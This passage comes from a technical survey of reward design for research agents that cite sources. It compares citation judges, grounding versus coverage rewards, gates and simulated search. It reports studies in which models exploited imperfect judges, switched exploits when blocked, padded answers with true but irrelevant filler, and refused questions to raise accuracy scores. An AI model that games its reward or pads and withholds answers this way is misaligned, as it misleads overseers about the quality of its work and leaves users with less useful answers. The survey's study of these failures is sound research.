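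All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Few honest answers succeed on these problems, so an accepted exploit stands out from its group and earns about 2.6 times the advantage it would on easy problems. When the team repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the winning type of exploit, the model began using another type only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how safe it was to use as a reward. On hard problems, the model exploited a 97.9%-accurate judge in all three runs, but exploited a related 93.3%-accurate judge in only one of three.

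These results come from one small model, and Lyu and colleagues did not test a citation judge. Research agents, however, produce unsupported claims without being made to. The medical agent MedAgent-R1 did so even before reinforcement learning. If a judge wrongly accepted a common kind of unsupported claim, that weakness would probably have high exposure from the first training step.

### Agreement with human annotators

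Judge models agree with people on most citations when the source text is short. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had two annotators label 70 clinical claims as fully, partly or not supported by the attached quotes. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the claims and with the other on 88.6%. The annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. In every disagreement the judge gave the lower grade, which is the safer error when its grades are used as a reward. But it accepted only 30 claims as fully supported, so its true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 9.5%.

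*Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the majority view of three annotators on five ways a citation can mislead. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three language models agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, which the study attributes to a stricter standard for overstatement.

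These averages can hide serious errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on legal citations with altered page numbers. In one case GPT-5 accepted a citation for a quotation about reading statements in context, although the cited page discussed competition between casinos. The study found that GPT-5 matched citations by topic, invented reasons why they offered support, and failed to check quoted words.

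A judge's verdict can also contradict its reasoning. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found five cases in which a judge reasoned that a claim was false but recorded it as supported. Training that uses only the recorded verdict would reward all five claims.

Automated checks can determine exactly whether a source exists in a fixed collection, but they are unreliable for open-ended references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, automated lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample.

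### Classifiers and language models

Classifiers return the probability that a text supports a claim, without explanation. Some are small models trained only for this task. Others, which their makers call decision models, answer any question with a fixed set of possible answers.

The largest comparison with human labels uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested two commercial decision models and a general-purpose language model, all unnamed, on a sample of 2,992 claims.

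| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The decision models and the language model have almost equal averages but make different errors. The decision models miss about a third of unsupported claims, compared with a fifth for the language model, so they would let more of an agent's bad citations pass. The language model rejects about twice as many well-supported claims, which could teach an agent to leave out good material.

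The decision models caught the smallest share of unsupported claims in news summaries that were several sentences long and mostly correct. Of 57 summaries with an unsupported statement, model A caught 21 and model B caught 19. The product that Hobbs and Hinson sell, which combines all three judges and checks summaries sentence by sentence, caught 33. The missed errors were typically a wrong time or quantity, or two sides swapped. A reward that grades a long cited passage as one claim, as DEEPRUBRIC's does, risks missing the same kinds of errors.

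Small classifiers also do better on some material than on others. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), the MiniCheck classifier matched human labels on 83.1% of about 3,000 claims from biographies, and GPT-4o matched 84.3%. But when *PremiseCheck* (2026), a method for fact-checking peer reviews, used a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck as its verifier, its score fell from 63.0 to 54.0, where 50 is chance. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a classifier's scores for summaries of clinical trials correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness, and the correlation was weakest for unsupported claims.

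The main reason to use classifiers is that they cost less than language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with three low-priced language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Classifiers that reason sentence by sentence save less. For example, the checker in *InFi-Check* (2026) costs between a third and a sixth as much as commercial language models.

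### Dropped caveats and misleading emphasis

A model that checks one claim against its source looks for a conflict between them, so it may miss an omitted caveat. The nearest evidence is from AI-written medical notes. In *One note in three* (2026), a panel of models from two families reviewed suspected errors and confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. It confirmed a similarly low share of the suspected cases where a note presented a plan or possibility as definite. Some of the unconfirmed suspicions were probably false alarms, so these figures don't show how many real errors the panel missed.

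*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found a similar gap in worked solutions to problems. Judges passed 78% to 99% of solutions with a required step deleted. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of solutions with invented facts but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. Passing a solution with a missing step is partly defensible because readers can often infer the step, but they can't infer a caveat that a report left out.

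Misleading emphasis is even harder to catch. Suppose the inspection of the Kelder Bridge found corrosion in one cable and eleven sound cables. A report could spend a paragraph on the corroded cable and never mention the others, and the inspection would fully support every sentence. A classifier and a language model would both give the report full marks if they checked each claim separately. A rubric item about the sound cables would catch the problem, but only if the rubric's writer had thought to include one. None of these studies measured how often judges miss misleading emphasis.

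### Judging whole reports

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which of several reports is better. They collected reports on the same tasks from research agents and from language models with web search, and scored them with the rubrics and judge models of two existing benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench. They then grouped reports that were close in length and quality. For DeepResearch Bench, the scores in a group could differ by at most 10 points out of 100.

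Three annotators who had or were studying for PhDs ranked each group, and the team dropped groups the annotators could not agree on. The annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The benchmark has 160 pairs, 138 groups of three, and 33 groups of four.

The team tested 19 models: eight language models that compare the reports and explain their choice, nine classifiers trained to predict people's preferences, and two models that derive a score from preference training. The table shows the accuracy of five of them.

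| Judge | Type | Better of two | Best of three | All four in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 91.9% | 60.1% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Language model | 87.5% | 79.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model | 81.9% | 91.3% | 31.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Classifier | 68.1% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Classifier | 66.3% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| Random choice | | 50% | 33.3% | 4.2% |

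Language models did clearly better on pairs of reports. GPT-4.1's figure may be too high, because the team had used it in an early stage of labelling some of the data. Reordering the reports changed some models' accuracy by up to 7 points.

When the language models scored reports one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, their accuracy dropped by an average of 24.8 points. Qwen3-235B got 52.5% of pairs right and DeepSeek-V3 got 50.6%, barely better than chance, largely because their scores clustered around 80 and 85. Rubric rewards also score reports one at a time, but they check specific items, and the judges in this test had no rubric.

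The benchmark can't show how well these models detect unsupported claims. Its labels come from scores for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following, readability and coverage of expected points, so a report with poor sources can be labeled the correct choice. When the team removed all web addresses from the reports, the language models' accuracy hardly changed. The team describes this as robustness, but it also means that a reward based on these judgments might penalize an agent little or not at all for leaving out its links.

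The best evidence on factual support is the team's review of 52 wrong judgments by three language models. In 33 of them, the judge relied on qualities that the rubric didn't measure. In four, it overlooked missing or invented references, and in another four it mistook length and formatting for depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a report with no references over one with 40. Its judgment acknowledged that the works mentioned in the report might not be real, but still praised the precision of figures such as a "60.82% power reduction". In another four cases, the judge lacked the relevant knowledge and labeled true facts as fabricated. The eight cases involving references or length and formatting are too few to estimate how common either problem is, but an agent could learn to exploit these faults most easily.

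### Graders that search for evidence

A grading model that can search for evidence relies less on what it learned in training. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters to check a claim by searching a fixed collection up to three times. The model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and lists the passages it relied on.

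reward = 2 × correct verdict × validity + evidence + format

The evidence score is the number of required passages the model listed, divided by the number of distinct passages in the listed and required sets combined. For claims that the evidence supports or refutes, validity is 1 if the model listed every required passage, 0.5 if it listed more than half, and 0 otherwise. If a claim needs three passages and the model lists two of them plus an irrelevant one, the evidence score and validity are both 0.5. With a correct verdict and the right format, the reward is (2 × 0.5) + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Listing exactly the three required passages gets 4, and correctly guessing the verdict without listing any evidence gets 1.

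When the team removed the validity term, the Qwen version learned a shortcut, and the share of attempts that listed all the required passages fell sharply after about 60 steps.

With the full reward, Qwen2.5-3B got both the verdict and the exact evidence right on 49.1% of claims in the FEVER dataset, up from 19.0%. It beat GPT-4o on four of five datasets by this measure, but its scores still ranged from 29% to 54%. It usually did worst on false claims. On FEVEROUS, it got 30.3% of supported claims fully right but only 11.2% of refuted ones, which are the claims a grader most needs to catch.

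*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to search the live web, open pages and decide when to stop, with at most 30 tool calls per claim. The model first had supervised training on 4,361 trajectories that GPT-5.1 had corrected step by step, then GRPO training on 7,483 claims it still found difficult. It averaged 70.4% accuracy over six datasets, compared with 50.6% for Qwen3-8B without this training but with the same tools, and 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with its own search.

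Its lead over GPT-5.4 comes from the three datasets that also supplied its training claims. The table shows the average published accuracies separately for these three and for the other three.

| Model | Datasets used in training | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with tools | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with its own search | 73.8% | 56.1% |
| OpenFC | 84.1% | 56.7% |

OpenFC's reward is 1 for a correct verdict, plus at most 0.2 for efficient searching and correct formatting. The reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence supports the verdict, so OpenFC could learn to answer from memory, as research agents trained on outcome rewards can. The validity term in Veri-R1's reward guards against this, but it requires training data that lists the right evidence.

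Searching also costs much more than reading a cited passage. OpenFC makes about nine tool calls per claim, or 90 for a ten-claim report. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), fact-checking one article with a search agent cost about 17 cents, two thirds of which went to web searches. At that price, checking the 71,680 reports from DEEPRUBRIC's training run would cost about $12,000, while the whole DEEPRUBRIC project cost about $1,700.

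Verifiers like these check whether a claim is true, so they would accept a true sentence that cites an irrelevant page. A reward that used them would still need a separate citation check. Neither team used its verifier to train a research agent.

### Grading with a second judge

Grading a trained agent with a second judge helps only if that judge makes different mistakes from the first. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The language models in their study gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of these cases for Jev and 86.5% for Decider, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Some of the shared errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, and the tasks were rubric judgments, not citation checks.

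A second judge can correct more errors on other tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, a set of judging problems. How much a second judge helps probably depends on the task and on how much stronger that judge is than the first.

The MedAgent-R1 experiment, which used separate models for training and grading, comes closest to the test that citation rewards need, but it covered only short summaries. No study of the judges compared here trained a research agent against one of them and then checked whether its citations also improved under an independent judge. None measured how often a citation judge's errors come up, such as how often an agent overstates a source and how often the judge accepts the overstatement.

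## Does a grounding reward make reports say less?

An agent can avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims, and even a judge that made no mistakes would reward it for doing so. A report with three well-sourced sentences has perfect citation precision but is little use to someone who wanted a full comparison of heating systems.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this trade-off directly. They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with several rewards and kept everything else the same. The models either received a document with the question or answered from memory, without searching, so the results may not carry over fully to research agents.

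### Scoring the same answers five ways

Half of the 4,000 training questions came with a document, and the other half were open questions from real chatbot conversations. For each question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points a good answer should cover. A third model merged the lists into a rubric of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. The rewards combine three scores:

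- **Grounding (G)** is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 if even one doesn't. For questions without a document, the judge may use general knowledge, so G then measures truth more than faithfulness to a source.
- **Coverage (C)** is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once the answer covers every required point.
- **Relevance (R)** is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions are to disregard factuality.

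Suppose a question about replacing a gas boiler has four required points: running costs, installation cost, insulation and performance in cold weather. A cautious answer covers two of them in five sentences, all supported. A full answer covers all four required points and no optional ones in ten sentences, nine of them supported. Assume only the full answer beats the untrained model's answer.

| Reward | Formula | Cautious answer | Full answer |
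|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding-only | G | 1 | 0 |
| Rubric-only | C | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × R | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Grounding and detail | G + 0.1 × log(1 + supported sentences) + 0.1 × R | 1.18 | 0.33 |

The rubric-only reward ranks the full answer first. The grounding-only reward ranks the cautious answer first, as do the two mixtures that include a rubric. Neither mixture can rank an answer with an unsupported sentence above an answer without one, because the unsupported sentence loses the 0.5 for G and the other terms add up to at most 0.5.

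The rubric matters when two answers have the same G. The cautious answer would tie with a fully supported answer that covered all four points under the grounding-only reward, but the more complete answer would score at least 0.16 higher under the combined reward. The rubric can also separate two flawed answers, which both score 0 under the grounding-only reward however much they cover.

### What happened to Qwen3-4B

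The table shows averages over four benchmarks of long answers. Grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence.

| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding-only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Grounding and detail | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Combined | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 |
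| Rubric-only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 |

The grounding-only reward nearly doubled grounding but lowered coverage by more than a quarter. The rubric-only reward raised coverage but lowered grounding. The combined reward improved both, though it raised grounding much less than the grounding-only reward did.

Answers became shorter under the grounding-only reward because each extra sentence is another chance for the whole answer to score zero. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being supported, a twenty-sentence answer earns the reward about 12% of the time and a ten-sentence answer about 35% of the time. The effect was stronger in early runs on the DeepSeek model, where answer length dropped sharply within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for answers too short to judge.

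One of the four benchmarks distorts the coverage averages. On biographies that the model had to write from memory, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.39 for coverage, while every trained version scored below 0.05, even the one trained only for coverage. The untrained DeepSeek model also scored about 0.05. The untrained Qwen score may therefore reflect a difference in the evaluation. Without this benchmark, average coverage falls only from 0.48 to 0.43 under the grounding-only reward and rises to 0.65 under the combined reward.

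The loss of coverage is clearest on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark where every question comes with a document. The last column below roughly estimates the probability that each claim is supported, based on the measured grounding and the assumption that claims fail independently.

| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Claims per answer | Implied support per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 92% |
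| Grounding-only | 0.81 | 0.43 | 4.6 | 96% |
| Combined | 0.58 | 0.75 | 15.4 | 97% |
| Rubric-only | 0.25 | 0.85 | 28.4 | 95% |

By this estimate, the claims did not become less reliable under the rubric-only reward. The grounding score fell because the answers were three times as long, so more of them contained at least one unsupported sentence. In the training curves, support per claim also changed much less than grounding or coverage. However, the longer answers would still contain more unsupported claims, about 1.3 each, compared with 0.8 for the untrained model and 0.5 under the combined reward.

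### A second model and unfamiliar tasks

The DeepSeek model started at 0.206 for grounding and 0.364 for coverage. The two rewards without a rubric raised grounding to about 0.50 but cut coverage to 0.163 and 0.223. The paper's summary and its per-benchmark results are inconsistent about which reward produced which coverage figure, so it is unclear which one reduced coverage more. The rubric-only reward again produced the highest coverage, 0.528, and the lowest grounding, 0.149.

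The plain sum of grounding and rubric coverage did best on this model. It scored 0.499 on grounding, about as high as the strict rewards, and 0.457 on coverage, well above the untrained model. Wang and colleagues recommend the combined reward, which scored 0.382 on grounding and 0.461 on coverage, because it did better on tasks unlike those in training.

Two tests covered such tasks. CL-bench gives a model new information and checks its answer against a list of requirements. In the other test, GPT-4.1 compares the model's creative writing with that of a fixed rival model. The table shows the share of CL-bench tasks solved and the share of writing comparisons won.

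| Reward | Qwen, CL-bench | Qwen, writing | DeepSeek, CL-bench | DeepSeek, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 12.6% | 20.8% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Grounding-only | 9.0% | 10.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Grounding and detail | 13.1% | 20.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Grounding and rubric | 13.5% | 18.0% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Combined | 13.6% | 29.2% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Rubric-only | 15.9% | 37.6% | 9.2% | 5.6% |

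It is again unclear which of the first two trained DeepSeek rows is which, but in either case the strict rewards cut that model's CL-bench score by more than half. Training the model to avoid unsupported claims therefore also made it worse at following a list of requirements and at writing fiction, where there is no source to misstate.

The advantages of the combined reward are less certain. It gained one point on CL-bench for Qwen and 1.2 points in writing for DeepSeek, and the paper reports no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. Creative writing has no sources, so the writing test mainly shows whether training has made the model terse.

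### Paying for more claims

Much of the same team had already tried to fix this problem without rubrics. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a long answer 1 point if every claim had support and 0 otherwise, then deducted up to 0.2 for thin answers and 0.2 for faulty formatting. A thin answer with no errors scored 0.8, while a rich answer with one unsupported claim scored 0 at best, so the deduction could not make the rich answer score higher.

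On FACTS Grounding, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with every claim supported rose from 47.1% to 82.4%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.5. For Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, the share rose from 35.0% to 82.3% and the number of claims fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The share of individual claims with support also rose, from 83.6% to 92.6% for Qwen.

After training, Qwen3-4B's share of fully accurate answers rose from 5% to 44% on a set of biography questions without documents. However, the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. The measure counts a refusal as fully accurate because it contains no false claim, so refusals could account for most of the gain.

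MiMo-7B also learned to hold back before it learned to answer better. On trivia questions, its rate of wrong answers fell steeply over the first 40 training steps, and its share of correct answers rose substantially only after that. Stopping training early would therefore have produced a model that was more cautious but not much better at answering.

The team tried two further terms to make answers fuller:

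- **A win rate.** A judge compared each answer with the untrained model's and gave a point if the new one contained more information, regardless of accuracy. This did not raise the number of claims. The team suspects that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the untrained model's long ones contained many errors.
- **A claim count.** This term was the number of claims divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, up to a limit of 1. It did make the answers longer, but it produced the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks.

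An invented statement adds as much to the claim count as a well-sourced one, so the loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Wang and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of claims that were supported. This slightly improved the accuracy of individual claims but made little difference to the share of answers without errors.

### Detail, relevance and filler

Counting only supported claims avoids paying for invented ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this approach with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also answered without searching. A program extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against Google results:

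reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

Here F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The weights λ and μ set the value of detail and relevance. The "grounding and detail" reward in *From Refuse to Richness* adapts this formula but replaces the first term with all-or-nothing grounding.

Adding 1 to the total avoids division by zero, but it also gives the model a reason to write more. An answer with one supported claim earns 0.5 from the first term, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, earns 0.9. A single error among ten claims lowers the reward by only 0.09 points, compared with a full point under an all-or-nothing reward.

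The team trained versions with different weights and measured them on six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new answer to the base model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
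| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

A precision reward did not shorten these answers. It increased the number of supported claims, but the answers became less useful because the model padded them. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in one early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

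The detail term encouraged more padding, and the relevance term largely stopped it. But increasing the weight on detail brought the padding back even with the relevance term in place. The team chose the version with precision and relevance as its main model. The win rates come from an independent grader, GPT-4o, which makes the result more convincing, although no people checked the answers.

An example shows why the padding is hard to remove. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and eight have support, so the first term is 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant statements, the term rises to 18 ÷ 21 = 0.86. This gain of 0.13 is larger than the 0.1 the answer would lose if the judge stopped preferring it.

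Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, call such statements filler claims. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five published methods, including this one, and compared the results on the same tests. No method substantially improved on the original model. With the method that uses the formula above, 36% of the biographies contained filler, and biographies with more filler earned a higher reward.

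This reproduction used only about a tenth of the method's original training, and the reward stayed flat throughout, so it provides little evidence of what full training would achieve. It also doesn't show that the reward causes filler, because the untrained model padded its biographies about as much as the trained one. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the average number of supported claims per biography from 12.0 to 10.6 for the untrained model and from 10.1 to 9.0 for the trained one. The falling win rate in the original experiments is stronger evidence that training encourages padding.

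Filler also inflates the usual measure, the share of claims that are supported. Discarding irrelevant claims lowered that share by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general questions. These drops are probably too large, because the model that labelled relevance often discarded relevant claims. When two of the researchers checked its labels, they were correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it discarded.

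A question-specific rubric has an advantage here because a fact about immigration law is rewarded only if the rubric includes it. This doesn't remove filler, though, because true extra statements aren't penalized. Rubric-only training increased the number of claims in Qwen3-4B's answers from 16 to 36, while coverage rose by only a fifth.

### A support agent that searches

Stoianov and colleagues trained a customer-support agent that does search, and varied the balance between precision and coverage in its reward. Precision again measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the answer, and coverage measures how much of a human operator's reply the answer repeats. In the table, an answer is flagged if it contains an unsupported or rule-breaking statement, and "need met" is the share of outcomes that address what the customer wanted.

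| Reward for Qwen3.6-27B | Text answers flagged | Need met | Requests answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 of precision and coverage of all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| F1 of precision and coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

There was again a tradeoff between precision and usefulness, although here the precision reward mostly made the answers less useful and only slightly less frequent. The last two rows show the effect of choosing the wrong coverage targets. About a quarter of the operators' claims were not fully supported by the knowledge base and customer records available to the agent. When the reward counted those claims too, more of the agent's answers were flagged. The same could happen with a report rubric that asks for facts the agent's searches can't find.

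The team replaced the F1 score with a formula that gives more weight to precision:

core reward = precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

An answer whose claims are all supported but that covers only half of the verified claims earns 0.65, while one that covers them all but has only half its own claims supported earns 0.50. The F1 score gives both 0.67. A fully supported answer that repeats none of the operator's claims earns 0.30 instead of 0, so the agent gets credit for an accurate answer that differs from the operator's. The change lowered the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%. The share of customers' needs met rose by 1.4 points, and the share of requests the agent answered in text fell by 1.6 points.

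The final agent, trained with further penalties, answered 88.9% of requests in text, and 8.6% of those answers were flagged. A version trained only to imitate a stronger model answered 60.2%, with 13.6% flagged. Checking claims against evidence therefore did not make this agent answer less often. However, the final agent addressed the customer's need less often, in 71.5% of cases compared with 80.4%.

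Stoianov and colleagues also tested the agents with live customers. In 800 conversations per agent, assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitation-trained agent's. The final agent closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 82.2%. Another version, given an extra reward for following the style and content of typical operator replies, closed only 78.6%, although judges preferred its answers offline. The helpfulness measures that developers add to prevent thin answers may therefore fail to predict whether the answers help users.

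These results come from one company, with a knowledge base of only about 47,000 tokens and short replies to customers. A research report draws on far more material and makes many more claims.

### Letting the reader choose

All of these rewards fix one balance between caution and detail during training. Gong, Chen and colleagues (*Factuality on Demand*, 2026) instead let the user state how much of an answer must be correct. They had Mistral-7B write biographies and rate its confidence in each fact, then removed the facts with the lowest ratings until the text met a target such as 80% or 100% correct. They then trained the model by imitation to write the shortened version when a prompt gave that target.

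The table shows how often the finished biographies met the target.

| Target for correct facts | No target in the prompt | Target in the prompt, no training | Target in the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Asking an untrained model for a stricter standard had no useful effect. After training, the model still missed the 80% target four times out of five. It met the strictest target more often than the looser ones, although any entirely correct biography also meets the 80% target. This suggests that it learned to write very cautiously when asked for 100% but did not learn the settings in between. The experiment used no search or reinforcement learning, so it shows only that a model can learn some control over the trade-off.

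### Gates and weighted sums

Two teams reached opposite conclusions about strict grounding. The gate in the MedAgent-R1 reward did not measurably reduce the medical agent's accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that all-or-nothing gates suppress useful content and that a weighted sum is better for long answers.

There are reasonable arguments for and against the gate. Chen and colleagues, who built the medical agent, argue that it clearly separates well-supported attempts from the others in the same GRPO group, which gives training a stronger signal. *From Refuse to Richness* objects that a gate gives an answer no credit for what it got right if it contains one bad sentence.

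However, the experiments test different things. The grounding-only reward that cut coverage had no other credit to withhold, so it was not a gate. It scored a complete answer no higher than a partial one, which gave the model no incentive to be complete. The medical reward also rewarded correct answers. Wang and colleagues state that multiplying coverage by grounding, which would be a true gate, has the same weakness as a pure grounding reward, but they published results only for additive mixtures.

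The number of claims in an answer probably explains much of the disagreement. The table assumes that each claim has a 90% chance of passing the check, independently of the others, and that GRPO compares eight attempts.

| Claims per answer | Chance that one attempt passes the gate | Chance that all eight attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 89% |

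With five claims, nearly every group contains a passing attempt that training can reinforce. With forty, most groups contain none, and a pure gate scores every attempt zero, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Small ungated terms in the reward, such as the medical agent's penalty for each search, could make the results worse, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. The agent might learn mainly to search less.

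A gate can also favour a shorter answer over a more complete one. Suppose a twenty-claim answer covers every required point and scores 0.8 for coverage, while a ten-claim answer covers half of them and scores 0.4. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing, as above, multiplying coverage by grounding gives the longer answer an expected reward of 0.10 and the shorter one 0.14. Under the equal-weight sum, the longer answer earns 0.46 and the shorter one 0.37. If each claim had a 95% chance of passing, the longer answer would earn more under both rewards, with 0.29 against 0.24 under the gate. A gate is therefore less likely to discourage detail once a model is reliable. The medical agent had learned from examples with well-supported claims before its reinforcement learning began.

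Access to search could also be part of the explanation. The medical agent could look for evidence when a claim had none. Qwen3-4B had only the document in its prompt, or no document at all, so it could satisfy a strict check only by removing or weakening the claim. The medical agent also did not simply say very little. Its evidence completeness was 82.6, and an F1 score that high requires it to have made at least about 70% of the claims on the physicians' lists, even if it made no others.

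The measurements also differ. An agent can answer an exam question correctly whether its summary makes two claims or ten, but a report's rubric coverage falls with every rubric item it omits. Unchanged accuracy therefore can't show that a gate leaves the content of long reports intact. Evidence completeness, the medical study's closest measure to coverage, applies only to short summaries.

Stoianov and colleagues also used a partial gate at one stage, multiplying their agent's reward by 0.4 + 0.6 × g, where g is a judge's score for following the company's rules. An answer that broke every rule kept 40% of its reward. This lowered the share of flagged answers from 26.7% to 17.2%, while the share of requests answered in text rose from 70.0% to 79.8%.

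They then replaced this single score with ten specific checks, each with its own weight, and a separate penalty for missing the customer's need. The share of flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of customer needs met rose by 10 percentage points. The new checks came from a review by professional assessors, so their content may have mattered more than the finer weighting. The weighted checks still multiplied the whole reward, so the comparison doesn't show that adding penalties works better than multiplying by them. It suggests that a penalty works better when its size depends on the fault.

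Nobody has compared a gate with a weighted sum on an agent that searches and writes long reports. Before training, a developer can generate several reports for each question, check their claims, and count how often every report for a question fails. If that happens for most questions, the agent would learn little from a gate, and a score based on the share of supported claims would be a safer starting point.

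## What changes when the agent trains on simulated search or a frozen corpus?

A research agent learns how to treat sources from the text its searches return during training. Many developers replace the live web at this stage with a frozen corpus (a fixed collection of documents) or a simulated search engine (a language model that writes the results). The same reward can then teach different habits, because the substitute determines whether the evidence exists, whether it is true and how closely the agent has to read it.

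### Why developers avoid the live web

In *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and about three searches per attempt, takes about 720,000 searches, and the paper puts the fees at over $500. The same pass would cost $360 at the price reported in *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), $0.50 per thousand searches, and about $6,600 at the rate estimated in *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), $587 for 64,000 searches.

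Live search is also slow. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, tool calls took 6,018 seconds with live search and 457 seconds with a local copy of Wikipedia.

Live search results also change within a week, as *DR Tulu* showed by repeating Google queries. Two training runs with different rewards, started a week apart, would therefore also differ in the evidence available to them. A frozen corpus removes that difference, which makes the effect of the reward easier to isolate.

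### How five substitutes work

ZeroSearch trains its agent on search results written by a language model. To build this simulator, Sun and colleagues had a model search Google while a judge labelled each returned document "useful" if it could answer the query and "noisy" if it could not. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write either kind on request. During the agent's training, the simulator receives the agent's query, the original question and its correct answer, and writes five documents of about 30 words each.

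A curriculum makes the results worse as training proceeds. With t as the fraction of training completed:

chance of noisy documents = start + (end − start) × (4^t − 1) ÷ 3

For agents with 7 billion parameters, the chance starts at 0, reaches 0.25 halfway through, and ends at 0.75, so most of the added difficulty comes in the second half. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent averaged 34.5% accuracy with the curriculum and 32.6% when the chance stayed at 0.5 throughout.

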